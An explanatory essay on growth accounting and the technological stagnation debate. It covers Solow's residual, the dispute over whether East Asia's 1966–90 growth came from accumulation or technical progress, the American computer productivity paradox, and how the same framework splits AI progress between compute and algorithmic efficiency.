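# Capital Accumulation, AI Progress and the Technological Stagnation Debate

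## How growth is divided between capital and technology

Economists attribute growth in output to accumulation, meaning more machines, buildings, software and hours of work, and to technological progress, meaning more output from the same quantity of each. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems improved quickly in the 2020s while companies rapidly increased their spending on chips, data centres, data and researchers. If AI improves because of this spending, the improvement may count as accumulation rather than technological progress. The distinction also helps in judging how much progress would continue if spending slowed, because accumulation and technology have very different prospects in growth theory.

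How growth is divided between capital and technology is part of a wider dispute about whether technology is stagnating. Rapid postwar productivity growth ended in the early 1970s and has not returned in most of the developed world (Sytsma, 2025, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*). Some economists see the slowdown as evidence that invention has become slower or harder. Others suspect that official statistics miss some of technology's effects, or expect AI to end the slowdown. Much of the argument depends on a single method of measurement, growth accounting.

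### The accounting

Growth accounting starts from a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is the level of technology: anything that multiplies output while capital and labour stay the same. Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, wrote technological change in this form in 1956. Turning each quantity into its growth rate gives a sum:

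growth of Y = growth of A + (elasticity of output to capital × growth of K) + (elasticity of output to labour × growth of L)

An elasticity is the percentage change in output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. Nobody observes the elasticities for capital and labour directly. In 1957 Solow inferred them from prices, a step he looked back on in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (Solow, 1987). In a competitive market, firms rent machines until the last one adds to output exactly what it costs. Capital's elasticity then equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually written α. If doubling both inputs doubles output, labour's elasticity is the remaining share, 1 − α.

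Most discussions of living standards concern output per hour of work, or labour productivity. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides, and separating the number of hours from the skill of the people who work them, gives the version that appears throughout the productivity debate:

growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth of labour quality + growth of total factor productivity

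Capital deepening is the term in capital per hour. Labour quality rises when workers gain education or experience. Total factor productivity (TFP) is A, the output obtained from each combined unit of capital and labour. Economists cannot measure TFP directly, so they find its growth by calculating everything else in the equation and subtracting, which is why they also call that growth the residual.

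Suppose output per hour in a hypothetical economy grows 2.5 per cent in a year, capital per hour grows 3 per cent, and capital's share of income is 0.35. Capital deepening then contributes 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 percentage points of the growth in output per hour. If improvements in labour quality, weighted by labour's share of income, contribute another 0.2 points, total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the remainder, 2.5 − 1.05 − 0.2 = 1.25 per cent.

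According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output in American private businesses outside farming rose 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital input rose 2.7 per cent and labour input 1.1 per cent, so combined inputs rose 1.7 per cent. Subtracting this from output growth gives TFP growth of 0.8 per cent (the published figures are rounded). Output per hour in the same businesses grew 2.2 per cent, so well over half of that year's gain in labour productivity came from capital and the make-up of the workforce.

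Early estimates attributed most American growth to productivity rather than capital, which surprised the economists who made them. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) compared the decade 1869–78 with the decade 1944–53. Net output per head had roughly quadrupled. Capital per head had tripled, but hours worked per head had fallen slightly, and labour had three times the weight of capital in the index of inputs. Inputs per head therefore rose only 14 per cent, while output per unit of input rose about 250 per cent. Using the 1870s as the base for the index reduced the productivity gain to 175 per cent, still far larger than the growth of inputs. Since economists knew little about what raises productivity, Abramovitz called its importance "some sort of measure of our ignorance". A year later, Solow calculated that American output per hour had doubled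 between 1909 and 1949. He attributed seven-eighths of the increase to technical change in the broadest sense and one-eighth to capital, a smaller share for capital than he had expected.

### Why accumulation runs into diminishing returns

The growth models of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, which preceded Solow's, assumed that each unit of output required a fixed amount of capital. This implied that a country with idle labour could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saved and invested. Solow thought this implausible, and in his own model, where firms could vary the mix of capital and labour, doubling that share no longer doubled growth.

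The reason is that extra machines help less when the number of workers stays the same. With a capital share of 0.35, doubling the capital stock raises output by about 27 per cent. Doubling it again raises output by another 27 per cent, but this time it takes twice as many new machines. In Solow's model the population invests a constant fraction s of output, and the workforce grows at a constant rate n. Writing k for capital per worker and f(k) for output per worker, and leaving technology unchanged,

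change in k = s · f(k) − n · k

The first term is investment per worker. The second is the investment needed to give new workers as much capital as existing ones have. In the usual case, f(k) flattens as k rises, while n · k rises in a straight line, so the two terms eventually become equal. Capital per worker then stops growing, and so does output per worker.

Saving more shifts the point at which this happens. With the same capital share of 0.35, doubling s eventually makes output per worker about 45 per cent higher. Growth is faster while the economy moves towards that level, possibly for decades. Growth in output per worker then returns to its old rate, which in this model depends entirely on how fast A grows.

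The result holds only if labour remains essential to production. Solow also considered a case where capital can produce output without workers. In that case, the return on extra capital never falls below a certain level, and an economy that saves enough can raise output per worker indefinitely without technological progress. Some forecasts of explosive growth from AI rely on a similar possibility, that machines will replace human labour almost everywhere.

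### Why the division does not show cause

Growth accounting divides growth arithmetically, without identifying its causes. If it attributes 1.05 points of an economy's growth to capital deepening, it does not follow that growth would have been exactly 1.05 points lower had investment been lower.

Better technology leads to more investment. Suppose A grows 1.25 per cent a year indefinitely, capital's share is 0.35 and labour quality stays constant. New technology raises both the return on machines and the income from which people save, so capital keeps pace with output. Output per hour eventually grows at 1.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.9 per cent a year. Standard growth accounting attributes roughly 0.7 points of this to capital deepening, yet capital per hour would not keep growing without the technology. For this reason some economists measure capital relative to output instead of hours. They then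 credit capital only when it grows faster than output, and count the investment that technology induces under technology.

Causation can also run from investment to technological progress, because much new technology reaches production only in new equipment. A factory that never replaces its machines gets little from better machine design. Solow called this embodiment, and by 1958 he had a model in which the rate of investment governed how quickly inventions came into use. He was puzzled that it fitted the data no better than the simpler model, and Edward Denison, who did much to refine growth accounting, concluded that embodiment explained nothing. Later evidence gave the idea more support. Edward Wolff compared seven large economies over the century from 1880 and found that TFP had grown fastest where investment was fastest, even though his TFP figures already excluded capital's ordinary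 contribution to growth. Solow favored the explanation that countries that invested heavily made the best use of a common pool of inventions, but he acknowledged two others. Some countries may be better at using technology for unrelated reasons, which makes investment there more profitable, or something else, such as good conditions for entrepreneurs, may raise both. A correlation across seven countries, which Wolff chose because they had data, cannot separate these explanations. The same difficulty arises with AI companies whose spending and models grow together.

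According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the residual, TFP, reflects organisational change and other gains in efficiency as well as technological change. It also includes measurement errors. When a recession leaves a factory idle for half the week, its machines still count as capital unless statisticians correct for their use, so TFP falls even though technology has not got worse. If price statistics miss the improvements in a new, more expensive phone, they overstate inflation, so measured output and TFP are too low.

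Leaving inputs unmeasured usually overstates technology's share of growth. Abramovitz pointed out that spending on health, education and research raises future output just as a new building does, though the capital statistics of his day left it out. Some of the technological progress that seemed to need no investment was therefore the return on investments that nobody had counted. Denison's later figures for the United States show how much the share credited to technology can depend on the detail of the accounts. He attributed 16 per cent of the growth in business output between 1929 and 1982 to better-educated workers, 11 per cent to the movement of resources into more productive uses and 11 per cent to economies of scale. Solow's original method would have left all three in the residual. Denison attributed 34 per cent to the advance of knowledge itself. Firms' spending on software, training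 and reorganising work raises the same measurement problem today.

These problems don't make the method useless. In *Total Factor Productivity*, Hulten (2000) defended the residual as a consistent framework for organising data on growth, despite its flaws, and Solow asked only that readers take such results as a qualitative truth and a guide to orders of magnitude. That seems about right. The accounts can establish that measured capital grew too slowly to explain a rise in output, but working out what would have happened with less investment requires a theory of why people invested.

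### The same division applied to AI

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that produce text and computer code. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, which developers set through training rather than by hand. In the first stage, called pretraining, a computer compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of a text with the fragment that follows, adjusts the settings slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. "Compute" means the arithmetic required for all these stages, counted in individual operations (FLOP), or the hardware that performs it.

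Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers have found that it falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, larger models and more data, and they call these regularities scaling laws. A typical scaling law sets loss equal to a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of compute, so machine learning has its own diminishing returns. With a hypothetical exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the shrinking term by about 11 per cent, and cutting it by another 11 per cent would take ten times as much again.

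Loss is an awkward measure of what a model can do for its users, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural zero, so a ten per cent higher score does not mean that a model is ten per cent more capable.

Compute is the input that corresponds most closely to capital. The counterpart of A is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Capability then depends on a product:

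effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company uses four times as much compute as it did a year earlier and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to split the growth between them using logarithms, which attributes about 56 per cent to compute and 44 per cent to better methods.

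This closely resembles growth accounting, with two differences. Economists take their weights from market prices, however imperfect, while AI researchers weight compute and efficiency equally because of how they define efficiency, and no market tests that weighting. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on small and very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate their definition with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, whose loss developers could match by 2026 with one seven-hundredth of the compute. They add that a fuller accounting would consider practical abilities and dependence on scale. Published estimates of yearly progress differ several-fold. Like TFP, algorithmic efficiency usually includes whatever the researcher did not measure separately, such as better training data.

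### Three meanings of investment-driven progress

People who call AI progress investment-driven can mean different things. The simplest meaning is that companies buy more of the same inputs and use last year's methods to train a larger model on more chips. This is capital accumulation in Solow's sense. It yields real improvements at a rising price, and it ends once developers stop increasing training compute.

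Investment can also make new methods worthwhile. Some improvements in training save little computing power on small models and a great deal on large ones, so a company with few chips would have little reason to adopt them. Accurate measurements of algorithmic progress could therefore differ, with such an improvement producing rapid progress on the largest models and perhaps almost none on small ones. The gain requires both the idea and the hardware, much as embodied technology requires both the design and the new machine. Slower spending would delay the benefits even if the idea already existed.

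AI companies also invest in research by paying researchers and buying experimental compute, the chips on which they try out ideas before the final training run of a new model. The resulting methods count as algorithmic efficiency, so they are recorded as technological progress even though they came from investment. Cunningham and colleagues treat improvements in efficiency as the product of research effort and the existing stock of ideas. On a steady path, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort stops growing, the pace of progress depends on how much past discoveries help with new ones. Progress continues but slows down when a one per cent larger stock of ideas raises the flow of new improvements by less than one per cent. Across industries from farming to semiconductors, this increase has been well below one per cent, and steady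 progress has required ever more research. AI might change this by doing part of the research, though Cunningham and colleagues estimate, in a rough calculation, that the effect is still too weak to sustain an acceleration without growth in outside inputs.

A single year of progress can contain all three kinds of investment, and better models also earn revenue that pays for more chips, just as better technology induces investment in Solow's model. A finding that compute accounts for half of AI's improvement therefore doesn't show how much improvement would remain if budgets stopped growing. The effect of a cut would also depend on where a company made it, since halving the compute in final training runs would leave its known methods intact, while halving its experiments would affect only later models.

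### Stagnation of the economy and stagnation of AI

The stagnation debate began with the economy, where the usual evidence is slow TFP growth. Stagnation of AI would mean that models improve more slowly, or that they improve only because companies spend more. Economic stagnation and AI stagnation can each happen without the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes much better at the narrow task of improving algorithms but hardly more valuable in most other jobs, so AI research accelerates and economic output does not. Even if AI improved broadly, national TFP growth, such as the 0.8 per cent for 2025, would combine its effect with everything else that affected efficiency.

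The economy could still gain from AI after the models stopped improving. Building data centres adds to capital per hour worked whether or not the next model is better, and firms can take a long time to learn to use a technology they already have. Electric motors were available to American factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but Sytsma notes that productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the rest of the factory as it was.

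## East Asian growth from 1966 to 1990: accumulation or technical progress

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, often called the Asian tigers, raised output per head by about 6 to 7 per cent a year from the mid-1960s to 1990, enough to double it every ten to twelve years. Growth was much slower elsewhere, at 2.6 per cent a year in the industrial countries between 1960 and 1994 and less than 2 per cent in developing economies outside East Asia, according to *Economic Growth in East Asia* (Collins and Bosworth, 1996). Most economists assumed that productivity in the tigers was rising exceptionally fast. In the early 1990s a few of them did the growth accounting and concluded that increases in capital and labour explained most of the growth, from which some inferred that it could not last.

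### Young's accounts of the four economies

*The Tyranny of Numbers*, by the economist Alwyn Young (1994), first shows how fast inputs grew. Between 1966 and 1990 the share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27 to 51 per cent, as birth rates fell and more women took jobs. This added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per head, which was 6.6 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for output per worker. The share of Singapore's workers who had completed secondary school rose from 16 to 66 per cent. Investment there rose from 11 per cent of output in 1960 to 47 per cent in 1984. In South Korea it rose from about 5 per cent in the early 1950s to almost 40 per cent by 1991.

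To estimate the capital stock, Young added up past investment in five kinds of asset and subtracted depreciation. Where the official series were too short, he extended them. For Singapore, he used cement imports to estimate construction back to 1947. He divided workers by sex, age and education and weighted each group's hours by its pay, so that an extra graduate counted as more labour than an extra worker without schooling. He relied on censuses rather than labour surveys because the surveys could be badly wrong. Singapore's 1990 census counted 20 per cent more workers than a survey had estimated a year earlier. For South Korea and Taiwan, he left out farming because land is an important input there and is hard to measure.

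| Economy | Output growth | Capital growth | Labour growth | Labour's share of income | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 0.47 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 1.9 |

*Growth in per cent a year. Source: Young. South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming.*

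Young revised some of these numbers for the 1995 journal version, but all his estimates for Singapore were within about half a percentage point of zero. Singapore's TFP growth is so low partly because capital, its fastest-growing input, has a weight of 0.53. With a weight of 0.35, the same growth rates would give TFP growth of about 0.8 per cent a year.

Estimates of TFP growth also depended on assumptions about farmland and the productivity of government employees. Earlier studies had put South Korea's TFP growth at about 4 per cent a year in the 1960s. Young traced this largely to farmland, which those studies counted as capital. Since the amount of land hardly changes, total capital seemed to grow slowly, even though buildings and equipment were growing by more than 10 per cent a year. In Taiwan, official statisticians assumed that government employees became more productive every year.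 Replacing this with the assumption used in most countries lowered Taiwan's TFP growth from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent.

Young concluded only that TFP growth in the tigers was within the ordinary range for post-war economies. It exceeded the United States' 1.4 per cent (1947–1973) in three of the four cases and was well below Japan's 4.1 per cent (1952–1973). TFP growth of 2 per cent a year still raises the output from given inputs by almost two-thirds in 25 years. In *Sources of East Asian Growth*, Hahn and Kim (2000) also judged East Asia's TFP growth moderate compared with that of developed countries, but found it high and sustained compared with that of other developing regions.

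### Krugman's comparison with the Soviet Union

Paul Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, based a forecast on such estimates. He started with the Soviet Union, whose growth had alarmed Western governments in the 1950s. In 1957 the economist Calvin Hoover thought that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one by the early 1970s. Other economists then applied growth accounting to the Soviet economy. Since it had no market returns on capital, they used returns from market economies at a similar level of development. They found that increases in inputs explained nearly all the growth. Efficiency had risen more slowly than in the West and, by some estimates, hardly at all.

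Soviet planners had moved millions of people from farms to cities, brought women into paid work, expanded education and invested a growing share of output in new factories. They could not keep increasing all of these inputs at the same pace, and adding more capital would bring diminishing returns. Economists could therefore predict a slowdown well before it became obvious.

Krugman saw the same pattern in Singapore. The share of people in work had almost doubled and could not double again. Most workers now had secondary schooling, and the next generation would not make as large a gain in education. The investment rate was already 40 per cent and could hardly rise to 70. He illustrated diminishing returns with an economy that invests a fifth of its output. At a 40 per cent return on capital, it grows 8 per cent a year. Once capital per worker has doubled and the return has fallen to 25 or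 30 per cent, investing the same share yields growth of only 5 or 6 per cent.

He forecast that East Asia would keep growing faster than the West for a decade or more, but more slowly than it had recently. He treated Japan separately because its efficiency had risen quickly during its years of fastest growth. For China, where the data were poor and estimates depended heavily on the starting year, he thought future growth of 7 per cent a year was more realistic than 10.

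The comparison fits Singapore's growth accounts much better than those of the other three. Krugman wrote that there was "startlingly little evidence of improvements in efficiency" across the tigers, which is hard to reconcile with TFP growth of about 2 per cent a year in Hong Kong and Taiwan. He also relied on Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau, who could not reject the hypothesis that the four had made no technical progress, but that is much weaker than showing the hypothesis to be true. Even for Singapore, the likeness was only in the growth rates. Krugman accepted that Singapore had always used its resources fairly efficiently and had simply lacked capital and educated workers.

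Krugman (1995) complained in *Cycles of Conventional Wisdom on Economic Development* that many critics rejected his conclusions as unthinkable without questioning the evidence. Chang-Tai Hsieh, by contrast, questioned the evidence.

### Measuring productivity from wages and returns

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, estimated TFP growth from the prices of capital and labour instead of their quantities. The method starts from the fact that an economy's output equals the income that people earn by producing it:

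Y = r · K + w · L

Here r is the real return on a unit of capital and w is the real wage. With α again as capital's share of income, the growth rates are

growth of Y = α × (growth of r + growth of K) + (1 − α) × (growth of w + growth of L)

Moving the quantities to the left gives

growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L = α × growth of r + (1 − α) × growth of w

The left side is the usual residual, and the right side is the price-based, or dual, measure. If an economy gets more output from the same capital and labour, workers or the owners of capital must be earning more.

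The price-based and quantity-based measures of TFP growth are equal by arithmetic when both use the same national accounts, so the price-based measure is informative only if its prices come from another source. Hsieh used separate evidence on the cost of capital. His results were close to Young's for Hong Kong and South Korea but very different for Singapore. Fernald and Neiman (2011) averaged Hsieh's estimates and compared them with Young's over periods matched as closely as possible. Singapore's TFP growth was 1.8 per cent a year by the price method and −0.5 per cent by the quantity method, while Taiwan's was 3.7 and 2.1 per cent.

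The disagreement over Singapore was mainly about the return on capital. In Young's accounts, the capital stock grew 3 per cent a year faster than output, while labour's share of income hardly changed. With constant shares, the return on each unit of capital must have fallen about 3 per cent a year, or by half over 24 years, and wages must have grown as fast as output per unit of labour, at 2.8 per cent a year. The price formula then gives TFP growth of 0.53 × (−3.0) + 0.47 × 2.8, or −0.3 per cent a year, as in the table. But Hsieh found that returns had stayed roughly constant. Replacing the 3 per cent fall with zero raises TFP growth to 1.3 per cent.

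Young rejected one possible explanation, that Singapore's national accounts overstated investment. In *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998), a reply to an earlier version of Hsieh's work, he argued that Hsieh's criticisms of the investment figures were invalid, and that Hsieh's own data gave results not far from the quantity estimates once he corrected errors of calculation and method.

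Fernald and Neiman showed how both sets of data could be roughly right. Singapore gave some firms, many of them foreign, cheap capital and tax breaks. Hsieh's measures of the cost of capital covered only firms without these advantages, so they left out the growing subsidies. Some firms also earned monopoly profits, which go to their owners but are not a return on capital. Statisticians include these profits when they count all income other than wages as the return on capital. Profits were falling relative to the capital stock, which made the return in Young's accounts fall faster than the true cost of capital. When firms earn monopoly profits, the income equation needs a third term, and neither Young's measure nor Hsieh's necessarily equals the growth of technology.

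Fernald and Neiman then estimated technology separately for the two groups. Output in the favoured firms grew almost 10 per cent a year while their technology got slightly worse. In the other firms, output grew about 6 per cent a year and technology improved. For the whole economy, technology growth was slightly negative and close to Young's figure. They worked from incomplete data, so the details could change. *Markups, Returns to Scale, and Productivity*, a study of Singapore's manufacturing, also allowed for market power, as well as economies of scale, and found average productivity growth twice as high as the conventional measure. Still, Fernald and Neiman's account explains why the two methods disagreed in Singapore, and it is consistent with the low estimate.

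### Buying machines and learning to use them

In *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth Theory* (1999), Richard Nelson and Howard Pack raised a different objection, which better data on returns would not settle. They agreed that capital accumulation was an important source of growth. But the tigers had also moved into industries new to them, and the size of their firms had changed. Nelson and Pack thought that learning to use the new capital productively, which they called assimilation, was critical to these changes, and that TFP estimates that neglected it could be wrong.

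Suppose a hypothetical mill has ten workers and ten looms, and each worker can run only one loom until trained to run two. Neither adding ten looms nor training the workers would raise output on its own, but doing both would double it. If capital earns 40 per cent of income throughout, growth accounting attributes 40 per cent of the growth to the looms and 60 per cent to TFP. This division is consistent, but it does not show that each change needed the other to have any effect.

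Real firms can usually substitute capital for labour more easily than the mill can. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the mill and one when capital and labour keep the same shares of income however much capital each worker has. Nelson and Pack, Hsieh, and Dani Rodrik argued that if the elasticity is below one and new technology makes labour more effective, the standard method understates productivity growth in countries where capital per worker rises fast. They reasoned that the extra machines would have added much less to output without the new technology.

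Young (1998) pointed out in his reply, *Paasche vs. Laspeyres*, that this raises one measure of productivity growth only by lowering another. The value of better technology depends on the capital that people have to use it with. In the mill, training doubles output if the twenty looms are already there and adds nothing if there are only ten. Technology therefore looks more important when it is valued with the capital of 1990 than with the capital of 1966. Young was right that the objection does not prove his estimates too low, but Nelson and Pack's main point still holds because neither measure isolates what investment would have achieved without learning.

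Economists still disagree. Park and Lau (2015) sorted studies of Asian growth into those that credited the adoption of foreign technology and those that credited capital.

### What happened to the forecast

Annual output growth in the four economies did slow, from roughly 7 to 9 per cent between 1966 and 1990 to roughly 2 to 4 per cent between 2011 and 2019. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 interrupted growth sharply, but it was a crisis of banks and currencies, not the gradual slowdown from diminishing returns that Krugman had predicted. He was too pessimistic about China, which grew about 10 per cent a year until around 2010.

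The slowdown is weak evidence that a small residual caused it. Economies that quickly become more efficient by copying foreign technology also slow down as they run out of technology to copy. Japan was Krugman's example of fast efficiency growth, and its economic growth fell from 8.9 per cent a year in the decade before 1973 to less than half that over the next two decades. Hong Kong, with the highest TFP growth in Young's table, slowed at least as much as Singapore.

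Krugman's evidence about inputs was more useful for forecasting. Once the share of Singaporeans in work stopped rising, annual growth in output per head would fall by 2.6 percentage points, whatever happened to TFP. He acknowledged that one could see this without formal growth accounting.

A forecast based on the residual also depends on the residual staying small. South Korea's TFP growth was about 1 per cent a year in the 1970s and 2.5 per cent in the 1980s, and Taiwan's rose from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. Projecting the 1970s figures forward would have been too pessimistic for both. In Singapore, by contrast, TFP growth rose to 3.9 per cent a year in the late 1960s and was negative in the next two decades. It remained low long afterwards, according to *Singapore's Productivity Puzzle*, a 2010 publication by Singapore's trade ministry. A small residual is therefore a reason to expect stagnation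 only if there is separate evidence that inputs are near their limits and that efficiency will not improve.

Even then, the limits can be further away than they seem. Singapore kept adding workers through immigration and investing heavily, and its output per person, adjusted for price differences, is now higher than that of the United States.

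## American computer investment and the productivity slowdown, 1973 to 2019

Growth in American output per hour fell from 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 per cent between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Firms spent heavily on computers in the later period. In July 1987 Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists came to call this the Solow paradox. Singapore, by contrast, had grown quickly with little sign of better technology.

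### Computers as a small part of capital

Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the common explanations and began with the simplest, that computers were on many desks but made up only a small part of output and of the capital stock. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated that the stock of computer hardware grew about 17 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s but earned only 1.4 per cent of business income. Multiplying the two gives about a quarter of a percentage point of annual output growth, out of a total of around 3 per cent, so on this view people had expected too much of computers.

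The income share is an estimate, because there is no market record of what a firm's own computers earn. Oliner and Sichel assumed that firms buy computers until the machines yield the same net return as other capital. On that assumption, a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68 per cent of its value in a year: 4 per cent as the net return, 30 per cent to cover depreciation and 34 per cent to cover the fall in computer prices. If firms were buying more computers than they could use well, the method overstated how much computers contributed to output.

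### The revival after 1995

Productivity growth recovered while economists were still explaining why it was slow. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) reports that the first official estimate of growth in output per hour for 1996 was 0.8 per cent, and that revisions had raised it to 2.7 per cent by 2007. The Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from about 1.2 per cent a year in January 1997 to 2.7 per cent in January 2001.

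Information technology (IT) here means computers, software and communications equipment. Growth accounting counts the growing use of IT as capital deepening, and efficiency gains in producing it as total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

| | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | 1991–95 and 1996–99 | 1973–95 and 1995–2000 |
| Rise in annual growth of output per hour | about 1.0 | 1.21 |
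| From more IT capital per hour | almost 0.5 | 0.61 |
| From TFP in making IT | about 0.25 | 0.34 |
| From everything else | about a third of the rise | 0.26 |

*Percentage points a year. Oliner and Sichel cover businesses outside farming and count only computers and the chips inside them as IT production. Jorgenson and colleagues also count the services of housing and consumer durables.*

Both teams therefore attributed most of the revival to IT, and more of it to using IT than to producing it. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, disagreed about the effect of using it. He also estimated that computer makers had added about 0.3 points, but he thought much of the remaining rise was cyclical, since output per hour usually rises in a boom. After correcting for the business cycle and changes in price statistics, he found no acceleration outside computer manufacturing.

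The revival involved technical progress as well as a large contribution from capital deepening. Jorgenson and colleagues argue that progress in chipmaking, which required a growing research effort, made IT much cheaper and led firms to substitute it for other inputs. IT prices fell 3.3 per cent a year between 1987 and 1995 and 7.3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000, while growth in IT investment rose from 13.5 to 22.2 per cent a year.

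### Quality-adjusted prices

These results depend on how statisticians measure computers. If a new model costs the same as last year's and is twice as powerful, they count one new machine as two old ones. In Oliner and Sichel's example, a firm with one new Pentium and two older machines, each half as powerful, has two Pentiums' worth of computing capital. Quality-adjusted prices can fall steeply even when the listed price does not change, and real investment then grows much faster than spending.

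When measured computer prices fall faster, measured computer output and computer capital both grow faster. Suppose that computer makers produce 1.5 per cent of a country's output, that computers earn 1.5 per cent of its income, and that statisticians have for years missed 10 percentage points of the annual fall in prices. Correcting the error raises output growth by 0.015 × 10 = 0.15 points and the contribution of capital by the same amount. Total TFP growth does not change, but 0.15 points of it moves from the industries that use computers to the industry that makes them. Output per hour grows 0.15 points faster, and growth accounting attributes the whole increase to capital deepening.

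If the country instead imports all its computers, correcting the price index raises investment and imports equally, so output growth stays the same. Capital still grows faster than statisticians had thought, so 0.15 points of growth move from TFP to capital deepening.

Oliner and Sichel inferred TFP growth in chipmaking from the falling price of chips relative to other goods, much as Hsieh inferred it from wages and returns to capital in East Asia. Lower profits could also have reduced prices, so they checked the margins of Intel, the largest chipmaker. These averaged 25 per cent of sales in 1996–99, up from 20 per cent in 1990–95, which suggests that costs had fallen.

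### The slowdown after 2004

IT investment slumped when the dot-com boom ended in 2000, but productivity growth rose. On Jorgenson and colleagues' figures, output per hour grew 3.09 per cent a year between 2000 and 2005, compared with 2.70 per cent in the late 1990s. IT accounted for only 24 per cent of the improvement relative to 1973–95, and much of the rest was TFP growth in other industries. They forecast growth of about 2.5 per cent a year for the next decade and saw little evidence that the economy would return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s, but it did so almost at once.

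Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, used a statistical test to find when a series' average growth changed. The test dated the end of the fast-growth period to the last quarter of 2003. Other measures of output and productivity gave dates in 2005 or early 2006. All of these dates come before the recession that began at the end of 2007, so the financial crisis cannot have started the slowdown.

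Fernald also traced the slowdown to the three-quarters of the economy outside housing, finance and natural resources, the industries most obviously caught up in the boom of the 2000s. The slowdown was especially evident in industries that made IT or used a lot of it. He concluded that IT had given productivity a large but temporary lift, and that the slower pace of 1973–95 was closer to normal. This fits the data better than a housing explanation, but it does not explain why the gains from IT ran out.

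Productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries. In *Why is productivity slowing down?*, Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2021) compared the years after 2005 with the preceding decade in five advanced economies. Annual growth in labour productivity fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, mostly because TFP and capital deepening contributed less.

### The stagnation thesis

In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit": free land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the many bright children whom schools had not yet reached. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 6 per cent in 1900 to about 60 per cent in 1960, a gain the country could not repeat. Krugman had made a similar argument about Singapore. Cowen thought the internet gave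 people a great deal of enjoyment but produced little revenue and few jobs. He expected the stagnation to end eventually.

Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) makes the case using a longer record. It estimates that TFP grew about 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 per cent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4 per cent from 2004 to 2014. Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed nearly every part of life, and that many of these changes could happen only once. Computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and information, and offices had made most of their gains from them by 2004. He forecast that output per hour would grow 1.2 per cent a year between 2015 and 2040, and expected ageing, slower gains in education, inequality and public debt to hold back most people's incomes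 further.

The investor Peter Thiel relied less on national accounts. In his essay *The End of the Future* (2011), he pointed to slow progress in energy, slower growth in crop yields, and passenger travel, which had become slower when Concorde retired in 2003. He has often contrasted rapid progress in "bits" with stagnation in "atoms", and has blamed heavy regulation of the physical world for much of the difference. His diagnosis is more hopeful than Gordon's in one respect, because governments can repeal regulations, whereas Gordon emphasizes inventions, such as running water, that can happen only once.

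### The case against stagnation

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, accepts that easy inventions run out but thinks technology also makes harder ones reachable. In *Secular Stagnation? Not in Your Life* (2014), he argued that science advances when it gets better instruments. Telescopes and microscopes made earlier discoveries possible, and computers and gene sequencing do the same today. The resulting inventions may come decades later, so recent TFP growth is a poor guide to them. His argument is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of stagnation, but it includes no growth rate that anyone could check.

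In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, treated innovation as the recombination of existing ideas. Each new idea adds to the stock available to combine, and using it does not use it up. They also argued that computing power had been doubling for so long that each further doubling was now very large. They attributed slow productivity growth to firms not yet having reorganised around digital technology, as factories had taken decades to reorganise around electric motors. The sociologist Paul Starr objected in a review that recent technological advances had not yet brought sustained productivity gains.

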